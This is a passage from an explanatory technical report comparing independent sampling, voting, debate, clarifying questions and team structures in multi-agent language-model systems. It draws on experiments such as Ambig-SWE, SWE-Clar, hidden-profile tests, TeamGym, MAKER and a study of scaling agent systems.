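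On easy claims, the staged schedule is only slightly faster than making one attempt at a time. On hard claims, it cuts the wait by more than a third but uses about 10% more attempts.

A slow checker can cancel out the time saved by parallel samples. Suppose the five samples in the first example are programs that each take 45 seconds to test. If the checker tests one program at a time, it finishes after 245 seconds. The 180-second debate produces a single program, so it finishes after 225 seconds including the test. With five checkers in parallel, the independent samples would be ready after 105 seconds.

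### When sharing out the work is faster

If every agent attempts the whole task, adding agents doesn't make any one attempt shorter. A team that divides the task can finish sooner. Its latency is the total time to plan, complete the longest part, and combine the results.

Suppose a task has six separate parts that take ten minutes each. One agent needs an hour, and so do five agents that each attempt the whole task. A team that spends five minutes planning, works on all six parts at once and spends five minutes combining the results needs 20 minutes. If one part takes 40 minutes instead of ten, the team needs 50 minutes.

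The proofs in the multi-agent system of Gloeckle and colleagues can be divided in this way, but changes to the program must wait until a stage of proving has finished. A program that needs several changes therefore needs several stages in sequence. With most of the models, separate agents solved more tasks than the team did.

### Parallel attempts in products

Google offers parallel attempts in a mode of its Gemini models called Deep Think. Researchers often use the term "parallel thinking" for independent samples followed by a vote or a selection, as *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) does. Google uses the term more broadly. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes a model that produces several hypotheses and critiques them before answering. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* adds that the model can revise or combine ideas over time.

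The attempts in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think are probably not fully independent. Google's description doesn't specify whether they are separate model calls or how long they run before they interact.

Parallel thinking can also be slow. According to Google, the version of Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad takes hours on complex problems. The version in the app is faster but reached only bronze level in internal tests. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes an internal version that explores several branches of a proof at once and can combine solutions. It then makes many verification calls one after another, which adds latency regardless of how many branches run in parallel.

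Google has disclosed less about how later versions work. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a mode that explores several hypotheses simultaneously, but these could be independent attempts or attempts that influence each other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* does not explain how the model makes or combines its attempts. It reports 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. But this version of Deep Think is built on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of parallel thinking. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release of a newer model, so these descriptions may not apply to Google's current systems.

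Ruan and colleagues list Grok Heavy among the systems that explore several solution paths, but their description does not establish whether the paths are independent. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes improvements in the newer model to working longer on difficult tasks and checking its own results more carefully, neither of which requires parallel attempts.

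## Experiments with ambiguous requests and divided information

Independent samples all come from the same prompt. If the prompt lacks a fact that the answer depends on, the model has to guess it in every sample. When the user's request is ambiguous, usually only the user can supply the missing fact. In other cases, several agents each have part of the information and can share it by exchanging messages.

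### Which Friday?

On Monday, 7 December, a user asks an assistant to book a table for "next Friday". The phrase can mean the Friday of that week (11 December) or of the following week (18 December). Three of five samples choose the 11th and two choose the 18th, so the vote returns the 11th. If the user meant the 18th, the booking is wrong, even though no sample contains a reasoning error.

Taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to return the model's most common reading. Suppose 60% of users mean the 11th, and the model also reads the phrase that way 60% of the time. A single sample then matches the user's meaning 52% of the time, a five-sample vote 54% and a very large vote 60%. No method that uses only the wording of the request can do better than 60%. Asking the user which date they mean would identify the right one almost every time.

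Disagreement among the samples can still reveal the ambiguity. If they split three to two, a program can ask the user which meaning they intended instead of returning the majority answer. But samples also disagree on clear questions that are difficult, so the program has to compare their interpretations of the request as well as their answers. Samples can also agree when the request is ambiguous. If the model interprets the phrase as the 11th in 95% of samples, all five choose that date 77% of the time, regardless of how many users mean the 18th.

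Asking the user a question ends the single turn, because the final answer then depends on a second message. It also takes some of the user's time. If a wrong booking wastes half an hour and a question takes half a minute, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of misreading the request is above one in sixty.

A debate among copies of the model can't replace asking the user for clarification. The agents may notice that the phrase is ambiguous, but they all have the same prompt, so by the data-processing argument their discussion adds no information about what this user meant. Debates also tend to end in unanimity, which would remove the split in answers that the program could have used to detect the ambiguity.

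### Answering at once or asking first

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much asking questions helps coding agents fix software faults, using 500 fault reports from GitHub, a code-sharing site. GPT-4o shortened each report so that important details were missing. Agents then tried to fix the fault in three settings: with the full report, with only the short one, or with the short one and a simulated user they could question. The simulated user answered from the full report, or said it didn't have the information if the report didn't contain it.

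Asking questions improved the results of all six models, by up to 74% relative to working from the short report alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. When Sonnet 4 could not ask, it explored the code at length and tried several solutions, but still did significantly worse than when it could ask. This extra work made the runs so expensive that the researchers limited them to 100 reports.

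The simulated user was more helpful than many real ones would be, because it also knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the cases in which it got this information and 37.9% of the others. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but some of the benefit probably came from facts that a person reporting a fault wouldn't know.

In that experiment, the prompt required the agents to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether agents could tell when a question was necessary, using a random mix of full and short reports. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the short reports. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, this fell to 18%, and Sonnet 4 asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any prompt, whereas Llama, when encouraged, asked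 them on more than 90% of both kinds of report. Most of these models therefore could not reliably recognise missing information, even when the short reports left out a great deal.

The questions also varied in quality. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions about what they could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average, including some it could have answered by reading the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user was unlikely to know.

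A newer test starts from requests that real clients wrote. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request for new software and could question a simulated client, who knew all the requirements but answered only what the agent asked. The agent then wrote the program without further help, and it succeeded only if the program passed every acceptance test. Two models went through the tasks under four conditions:

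| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incomplete request and supplied files | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions before coding raised success by 43 points for Luna and 34 for Flash. Some of the failures without questions probably came from details that no one could guess, such as how to start the program or the format of its output. The success rates also understate how much the agents that asked no questions got right, because a task has about five requirements and missing one fails the whole task. Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements without questions, compared with 82.7% when it asked first.

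Neither experiment gave the silent agent several attempts followed by a vote. Voting would probably not help much, because every attempt would have to guess the same unstated requirements. Selection with the acceptance tests could help, but those tests contain the client's requirements, so an agent that submits programs until one passes is in effect asking the client.

Agents often stopped asking questions too early. When they began coding, the nine models in the main comparison had full information about only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, completing 67% of the tasks.

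Jialei Li and colleagues suggest that questions during coding do worse than questions beforehand because an agent that learns new facts halfway through may confuse its earlier assumptions with the current requirements. Their separate test of understanding fits this explanation. Luna's answers to questions about the requirements scored 59.0% when it had questioned the client while coding and 71.8% when it had done so beforehand. But real clients can't always provide everything in advance. In the original Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the first request, about 31% of those requirements came after the first quarter of the conversation.

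### When a request arrives in pieces

A second turn can itself make a model less accurate. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided each of 600 complete requests into small pieces. In one request, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the message about melting gets three hours instead of five.

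A simulated user revealed at most one piece of the request per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. The average score was 39% lower than when models received the complete request at once, even though a model could answer several times and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a right answer.

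Rewording the requests explains little of the loss, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the researchers listed all the pieces in one message. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

This result is consistent with the benefit of asking. Laban and colleagues compared receiving information gradually with receiving the same information at the start, whereas the software experiments compared it with never receiving the information. A complete request works best. If the request is incomplete, getting the rest over several turns is usually better than guessing, but the model may not make full use of the answers.

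Models often proposed a complete solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then stuck to it when later messages contradicted it. They also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, dividing the request into just two messages was enough to lower performance. Lowering the temperature hardly helped.

The researchers tried two remedies on four of the tasks. The table gives the average scores out of 100:

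| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

When the conversation ends with a full reminder, that message contains the same information as the list, but the scores are 14 to 18 points lower. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which therefore seems to hurt performance even after the model has every fact. A model's own replies can evidently mislead it much as another agent's messages can.

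*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have occurred in any second attempt. In a control on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, however, answering again without the earlier replies scored about 36 points higher than answering again with them.

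Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by an average of 2.7 points across all tasks and models, but the effect depended on the task. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 13 points on programming, where earlier replies may contain useful work. Deleting everything the model has written is therefore a poor general rule.

Newer models still lose accuracy in long exchanges, though somewhat less. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated its test. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Jinnan Li and colleagues found that all five of their models did worse when the request arrived in pieces, with drops ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*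 (2026) found a gap between complete and gradual requests with every method of retrieving documents, and the method that did best on complete requests lost the most.

The loss may partly reflect how the simulated users behave. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they don't correct a model's wrong assumptions, whereas many people would. Rewriting the users' input to clarify their intention recovered much of the lost performance. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on mathematics problems, although the smallest model became worse at complete requests.

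These results suggest a way to combine questions with independent sampling. A program can first collect the user's answers, then write them into one complete request and start several attempts that never see the earlier conversation. Similarly, The Decoder reports that the researchers recommend having the model summarise the user's requests and starting a new chat with the summary. A vote over the attempts can then correct random mistakes, which it could not do while the request was unclear. The summary must be accurate, because any error in it will affect every attempt.

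### Four agents with different facts

The hidden profile is the standard test for cases where the missing facts belong to other agents. Social psychologists introduced it in the 1980s to study how groups of people pool what they know. *Consilience* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It cites a 2012 meta-analysis of the human studies, which found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew.

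For example, four agents have to choose between two job candidates, A and B. All of them know the same three points in favour of A, and each also knows a different point in favour of B. Each agent knows more points for A than for B, so all four vote for A. But together they know four points for B and only three for A, so B is the better choice if all points count equally.

Extra independent samples only make A's victory more certain. To choose B, the agents have to exchange their private points and use them.

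Researchers also give all the facts to a single agent to separate failures of communication from failures of reasoning. According to *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), this agent's accuracy shows what a group could achieve if it shared everything. If the group's score is low before the discussion, that confirms the group can't succeed without sharing.

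### A debate that beats a vote but loses to chance

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 200 problems, each with four options. All agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong option, the decoy. Six further criteria favoured the right option, and each agent saw two of them. The results were:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the facts | 777 | 92.5% |
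| Vote over five answers, one per agent | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote over thirty answers | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 34,819 | 24.8% |
| Random choice | – | 25.0% |

The debate scored 17 points higher than a vote (95% interval 12 to 23) with almost the same number of tokens. Adding more votes made the voting result worse, as expected when the most likely answer is wrong.

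But this doesn't show that the agents combined their facts. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the real messages with messages from other problems, a control he also used on MMLU-Pro, the agents scored 6.6 points higher than in the real debate. The real messages probably reinforced the decoy. In the logs he examined, 78.7% of the opening answers named it. An agent whose four peers also chose the decoy abandoned it only 4.4% of the time after reading their real messages, but 63.0% after reading irrelevant ones. Irrelevant text moved the agents away from the decoy and towards a more or less random choice, which raised their score.

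The control is imperfect because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate and because the same four candidate names appeared in every problem, so a message about another problem could still recommend one of the options. Still, a group that does worse than chance has plainly failed to use its information.

One cause was that the agents left out information. All five mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of the problems. Full disclosure wasn't always necessary, since some criteria were known to more than one agent, but it would have given the group every fact it needed. In a smaller test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B solved all 50 problems when it had every fact, but none when the facts were split between agents. Private thinking, which the other agents could not read, made up 94% of its text.

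### Stronger models on hidden profiles

Larger models can do much better. In August 2026, Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices between two options, such as job candidates, investments or properties. It ran the test 400 times with each model and counted a run as a success if the better option won a majority of the votes after the discussion. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85% of runs. Groups of the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

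Four agents voting at random between two options would give the better one a majority of three or four votes in 31% of runs. This is lower than the 50% expected from a single coin toss because a two-to-two tie isn't a majority. Most of the models therefore did about as well as random voters or worse. Their failures resembled those of human groups, in which members either keep a private fact to themselves or mention it and then give way to the apparent consensus.

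An agent can't solve this just by trusting a lone source more, because that source may be lying. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent made decisions from the reports of four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy on a route-finding task fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a capable model can learn to be open to new facts without believing everything it reads.

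Hidden profiles are deliberately difficult because the shared facts point to the wrong answer, so a group that ignores its private facts is almost bound to fail. In ordinary work, the shared facts may well point to the right answer, and a vote among partly informed agents might then be good enough. The low scores therefore may not be typical of all teams with divided information.

### Real documents without a planted decoy

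In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. For most problems, they identified a minimal set of facts that determine the answer, so that removing any one leaves the answer uncertain. For instance, to calculate a payroll tax, a team may need both the tax rule and the amount a worker named George received, $5,012.

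The experiment had three conditions. In the first, one model received all the necessary facts. In the second, each member of a team received one of these facts. In the third, the members had to find their facts in documents they received. A coordinator, another model call, chose which member to question next and gave the final answer.

Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, splitting up the facts lowered success by 22.9 percentage points on average, and having to find them in documents lowered it by a further 19.9 points. Communication accounts for only part of the second loss, because a single model can also overlook a fact in a long document.

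The coordinator's questions caused some of the failures. In one experiment on 59 finance problems, a single member had all the necessary facts except one. The coordinator almost always called on the members who had the facts, but its narrow questions often drew out only part of what they knew. Teams whose members all spoke in turn, without a coordinator's questions, did 31.4 points better. This gap was only 17.8 points when each member had one fact. When a plain invitation to contribute replaced the coordinator's questions, the gap was no longer larger for teams in which one member had most of the facts.

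Messages from team members who had none of the necessary facts could greatly reduce success. On 44 tax problems, teams succeeded only 21.2% of the time when such members had documents to read and report on. When Park and colleagues deleted those members' messages, left all others unchanged and had the model make the final decision again, success rose to 68.9%. Irrelevant messages had helped in the hidden-profile debate by disrupting agreement on a wrong answer. Here the useful facts were already in the conversation, and the additional messages distracted or misled the model making the decision.

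Very short messages also caused failures. Raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success on two sets of legal problems from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens did not improve success further.

Members don't always need to read each other's messages. In one arrangement, they all reported at the same time and a separate model made the decision from their reports. This worked less well than having members speak in turn when the decision-maker was the same Qwen3 model as the members, but it worked best when GPT-5.5 decided. Speaking in turn lets members combine facts as they go, but it also lets them repeat each other's mistakes. A strong final reader can do more of the combining itself. Simultaneous reports require only one round of waiting before the decision, so a team with such a reader can get most of what it needs from very little exchange.

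Training can make team members share more. Park and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5-7B teams by rewarding only the quality of their final decisions. On new finance problems with four members, the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. In one of the training runs, the share of conversations in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. In a separate comparison, the researchers swapped conversations between trained and untrained teams to find the source of the gain. An untrained decision-maker scored 56.6% with the trained team's conversations and 50.0% with the untrained team's. Training the decision-maker did not help when the conversations came from the untrained team, so the improvement came from the discussion.

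In a second experiment, the training raised teams' scores from 12.0% to 22.4% on contracts similar to those they had trained on. On merger agreements, their scores rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%, even though every member now spoke.

### When the facts can go into one prompt

By exchanging messages, agents can get facts that no vote among isolated agents could recover, but most of the groups in these tests used those facts far less well than a single model that had them all. Copying all the facts into one prompt is usually better, if the agents' owners can do it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, this raised accuracy from 18.2% to 92.5% and used about one-thirtieth of the debate's tokens. The owners can then sample several independent answers to the complete prompt and take a vote.

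Models still need to exchange information when the material is too long for one model, when the owners of the documents can't share them, or when an agent discovers a fact during its work that nobody could have included at the start. Mythos 5 reached 85%, which shows that a strong model can usually pool short lists of facts. The further loss of almost 20 points in TeamGym indicates that finding the important facts in real documents is still a substantial obstacle.

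## Experiments on multi-step tasks, where errors build up

An agent that repairs software or prepares a financial report takes many steps, and each one starts from the results of earlier ones. If it copies revenue from the wrong year at step 5, the growth rate at step 20 and the recommendation at step 40 will be wrong too, even if it makes no further mistakes.

A vote over several finished runs may select one without mistakes, but it can't repair a run that has them. It also can't undo what an outvoted run has already done, such as emailing the wrong customer or deleting a file. Even correct runs can cause trouble, because five of them would send the same email five times. Independent runs therefore need separate copies of the files and accounts they work on.

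Suppose a task has 100 steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.99 and never corrects a mistake. A run then succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. At least one of five runs succeeds 90% of the time, but someone has to recognise which one. If the result is a single number and all the failed runs end in different numbers, a vote finds the right number about 66% of the time. If the result is a program or a long report, two correct runs will rarely match.

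Voting at every step works better here and uses fewer calls, 300 instead of 500. Three samples propose the next step, and the software carries out the proposal that at least two share. If errors are independent, the vote goes wrong on 0.03% of steps, so 97% of runs succeed. Voting at every step also suits irreversible actions, because the vote happens before the action.

The result changes if the errors are concentrated. Suppose 99 steps never fail, while one fails 60% of the time, always in the same way. Most samples agree on the mistake at that step, so a vote makes it more likely. The table also includes a reviewer that reads each proposed step, accepts every right one and sends back 90% of the wrong ones for another attempt:

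| Method | Calls | 1% error on every step | One step with 60% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | 37% | 40% |
| Three-way vote at every step | 300 | 97% | 35% |
| Five runs with perfect selection | 500 | 90% | 92% |
| Reviewer at every step | About 200 | 90% | 87% |

The reviewer is the only method in the table in which one call reads and rejects another's work, and it handles both kinds of error well. But a reviewer built on the same model may miss the mistakes the model tends to make.

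### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system called MAKER used voting within the task to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure. Earlier work cited in the paper reported that leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

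MAKER works as follows:

1. A model call receives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. It returns one move and the position that follows.
3. The software discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or have the wrong format.
4. It keeps drawing samples until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position becomes the input for the next step.

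If a sample is right with probability p and all wrong samples agree, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the three-vote lead that MAKER requires gives a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves without a mistake. A fixed vote among three samples gives only a 4% chance, although it uses almost as many samples on average. The difference comes from the rare steps on which the samples split two to one, because the fixed vote accepts the majority while MAKER draws more samples.

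The vote lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Putting more moves in each step increases the number of samples needed much more. At 99% accuracy per move, a sample of 100 moves is entirely correct 37% of the time. A sample of 1,000 moves is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so finding two matching correct answers would take tens of thousands of samples.

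Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and completed the puzzle without an error. In a preliminary test, they ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step on which both runs were wrong. Errors were less independent in the full run, where one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time.

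In MAKER, the model calls that vote on a move don't receive each other's answers, so each step is independent sampling followed by a vote. The only communication is the position passed to the next step. The MAKER paper nevertheless describes the result as an advantage of multi-agent systems. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets MAKER as combining division into small tasks with cross-checking, though it concedes that repeated random samples differ from the exact checks in its own theory.

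The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and a short program could have produced the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they aimed to test reliable execution. They also acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole process fail.

### Steps that most samples get wrong

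In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of n pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than the large Hanoi puzzle requires. Again the prompt contained the strategy, and the researchers made a separate call for each move. They added MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three, but not its filter for suspicious replies.

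On the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps were nearly free of errors, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. The table gives the share of 50 runs that succeeded:

| Model | Pieces per block | Moves | One sample per move | Vote on each move | Vote with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
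| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 with voting always succeeded with 14 pieces, never with 15, and almost always with 16. A few difficult positions that occur in some versions of the puzzle can explain this pattern, but the length of the task can't. At those positions the margin is negative, so more votes make the wrong move more likely to win.

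The last column shows the researchers' remedy. When the samples for a move disagree, the software prompts the model for the next eight moves instead of one. It starts some of these longer samples one move earlier and discards any that contradict a move already made. It then decides the disputed move by a vote among the remaining samples. Looking ahead can reveal the consequences of a bad move, which lets the model correct it. Starting one move earlier also helps GPT-5.2, because it is more accurate on a difficult step right after solving an easier one.

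The longer samples are generated independently, so this improvement comes from giving each sample more context rather than from discussion. Lookahead can also lower the success rate. With 14 pieces, a Qwen model succeeded in every run with plain voting but in only 84% of runs with lookahead. Lookahead starts only when samples disagree, so it doesn't catch a mistake that every sample makes.

The difficult steps also differed between models. A vote among different models might therefore get a step right even if one of them usually gets it wrong, though Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but did not test it.

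### Which steps can be put to a vote

Voting at each step suits tasks that meet four conditions. Someone has to know how to divide the task into steps, and a short description of the current state must contain everything the next step needs. The right answer must also be the most likely one at every step, and a program must be able to recognise when two answers agree.

Separate samples can usually give exactly the same answer when the output is a move in a game, an amount on an invoice or a choice from a list of tools, but usually not when it is a paragraph, a database design or a plan for an investigation. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over five samples raised the score by only 2.0 points on a programming test and 0.5 points on a test of function calls, which the paper attributes to answers that rarely match exactly.

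Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, but its mistakes would add a new source of error. In an early experiment on multiplying large numbers, they also had some agents propose ways to divide the task and others vote on the proposals. They call the results promising. It is still unclear how many useful tasks can be divided finely enough, and a method that needs the whole plan in advance can't easily handle something unexpected at step 50.

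### One agent against four kinds of team

In many practical tasks, the agent learns something new from every search or command. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams on six benchmarks of this kind. The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, benchmark and team structure, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, had presented an earlier version with 180 configurations.

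They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Three independent agents work without messages, and the system combines their outputs at the end.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator that directs three agents and checks their work over up to five rounds.
- A decentralised team of three agents debates for three rounds and then votes.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

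These are the average success rates for all but the hybrid teams. Some of the figures for independent agents are calculated from percentage changes, and the last two rows are averages of the published results for nine models:

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
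| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32.2% |

The largest gain was on financial analysis, where the centralised team succeeded 81% more often than one agent, an increase of 28 percentage points. The work divides naturally, since one agent can study revenue while others look at costs or competitors. But the independent agents gained about 20 points without exchanging messages, so most of the improvement over one agent didn't require communication.

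The largest loss is on PlanCraft, where independent agents succeeded 70% less often than a single agent. This test requires an agent to craft an object from a limited inventory by taking steps in the right order, and each step changes what is available for the next. All the teams did much worse than one agent. The best of them, the hybrid team, succeeded 34.6% of the time. Exchanging messages did not make up for dividing a task whose steps depend so closely on each other.

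Part of the loss may come from how the experiment equalised budgets, since each agent in a team got fewer steps so that the total would match. The independent teams took 11.4 turns on average, or about 3.8 for each of the three agents, while a single agent took 7.2. If a task needs seven steps in sequence, three short attempts are worse than one complete attempt.

However, the coordinated teams seem to have used far more resources overall. Kim and colleagues report that they matched all systems for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But on the first four benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents while having only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. By the same calculation, independent teams used only about 1.3 times as many as a single agent.

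The two benchmarks added later weaken the case against independent agents. On Terminal-Bench, independent agents did slightly better than any other arrangement, including the hybrid teams, which averaged 29.4%. Both benchmarks had only 20 tasks per model, so small differences mean little. Newer models also gave mixed results on web research. With GPT-5.2, independent agents scored below a single agent (35% to 45%), but they scored above one with Gemini 3 Pro (40% to 36%) and Gemini 3 Flash (36% to 34%).

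### Joining outputs is not voting

According to the methods section of Kim and colleagues, the independent teams' outputs were combined only by synthesis, which joins them into one result, with no majority vote or cross-checking. So these teams do not test single-turn aggregation by voting. Only the decentralised teams are described as voting, and they voted after a debate.

The two operations treat mistakes in opposite ways. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, analyses a joined result that fails whenever any of its parts is wrong. If n agents each make a mistake with probability p, the joined result fails with probability

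1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is at most n times the failure rate of one agent. With three agents and p = 0.1, it fails 27.1% of the time. If a central reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the rate drops to 14.3%. A majority vote among three agents that all answer the same yes-or-no question would fail only 2.8% of the time.

Joining the agents' outputs makes sense when the agents have done different parts of a task. When they have all attempted the same task, joining loses the main benefit of repetition, because one agent's mistake can end up in the result even if the other two were right. *Synthesis is not error correction*, a short personal note, uses the same distinction to explain why the independent teams did poorly while MAKER succeeded.

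The experiment therefore shows only that merging the unchecked work of three agents with shortened runs often does worse than letting one agent finish, a narrower claim than the label "independent" suggests. It doesn't show how well three or five complete runs would do if a vote or a checker chose among them. PlanCraft would suit that test because the game itself determines whether an agent has crafted the object.

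### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues obtained them by analysing the tokens in execution traces, the records of what agents wrote and did. They used one value for each kind of team across all six benchmarks. They distinguish this trace-level measure from a task-level one, which divides a team's failure rate by that of a single agent.

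The task-level ratios are far smaller. On the first four benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for centralised teams was 1.01. A task-level ratio of 17.2 would be impossible, since even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often as a single agent. Banu also warns against putting the reported factors into the formula for joined outputs, under which three agents could amplify errors at most threefold.

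The study also points to a moderate effect on factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more of these errors than single agents, while teams with some checking made 22.7% fewer on average. This fits the idea that an orchestrator or a peer can catch mistakes before they reach the result. But getting fewer facts wrong did not make centralised teams more successful overall, and the comparison again did not include a team that votes without talking.

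The earlier version also reported that amplified errors do more harm on tasks with many tools, but that effect is no longer statistically significant when all six benchmarks are included.

### Gains that fade above 45%

Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This may be because a strong agent leaves fewer failures to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The threshold model from the theory of debate predicts a similar pattern, because a group with many right answers has more of them that an exchange could turn wrong.

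The results for software repair and command-line tasks appear to fit a 45% threshold well. The best of the four teams outperformed the single agent in all nine pairs of model and benchmark where the agent scored below 45%. In the nine pairs where the agent scored 45% or more, the best team did better only once, when a decentralised GPT-5 team solved 70% of the software tasks and a single agent solved 65%.

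But this comparison exaggerates the pattern. Each score comes from 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 points either way. When a single agent scores low partly through bad luck, the best of four other attempts will usually look better, even if teams have no real advantage. Teams likewise tend to look worse when the single agent's score is high through good luck. In five of the nine low-scoring pairs, the independent team was the best or tied for best, so the gains there can't all come from communication.

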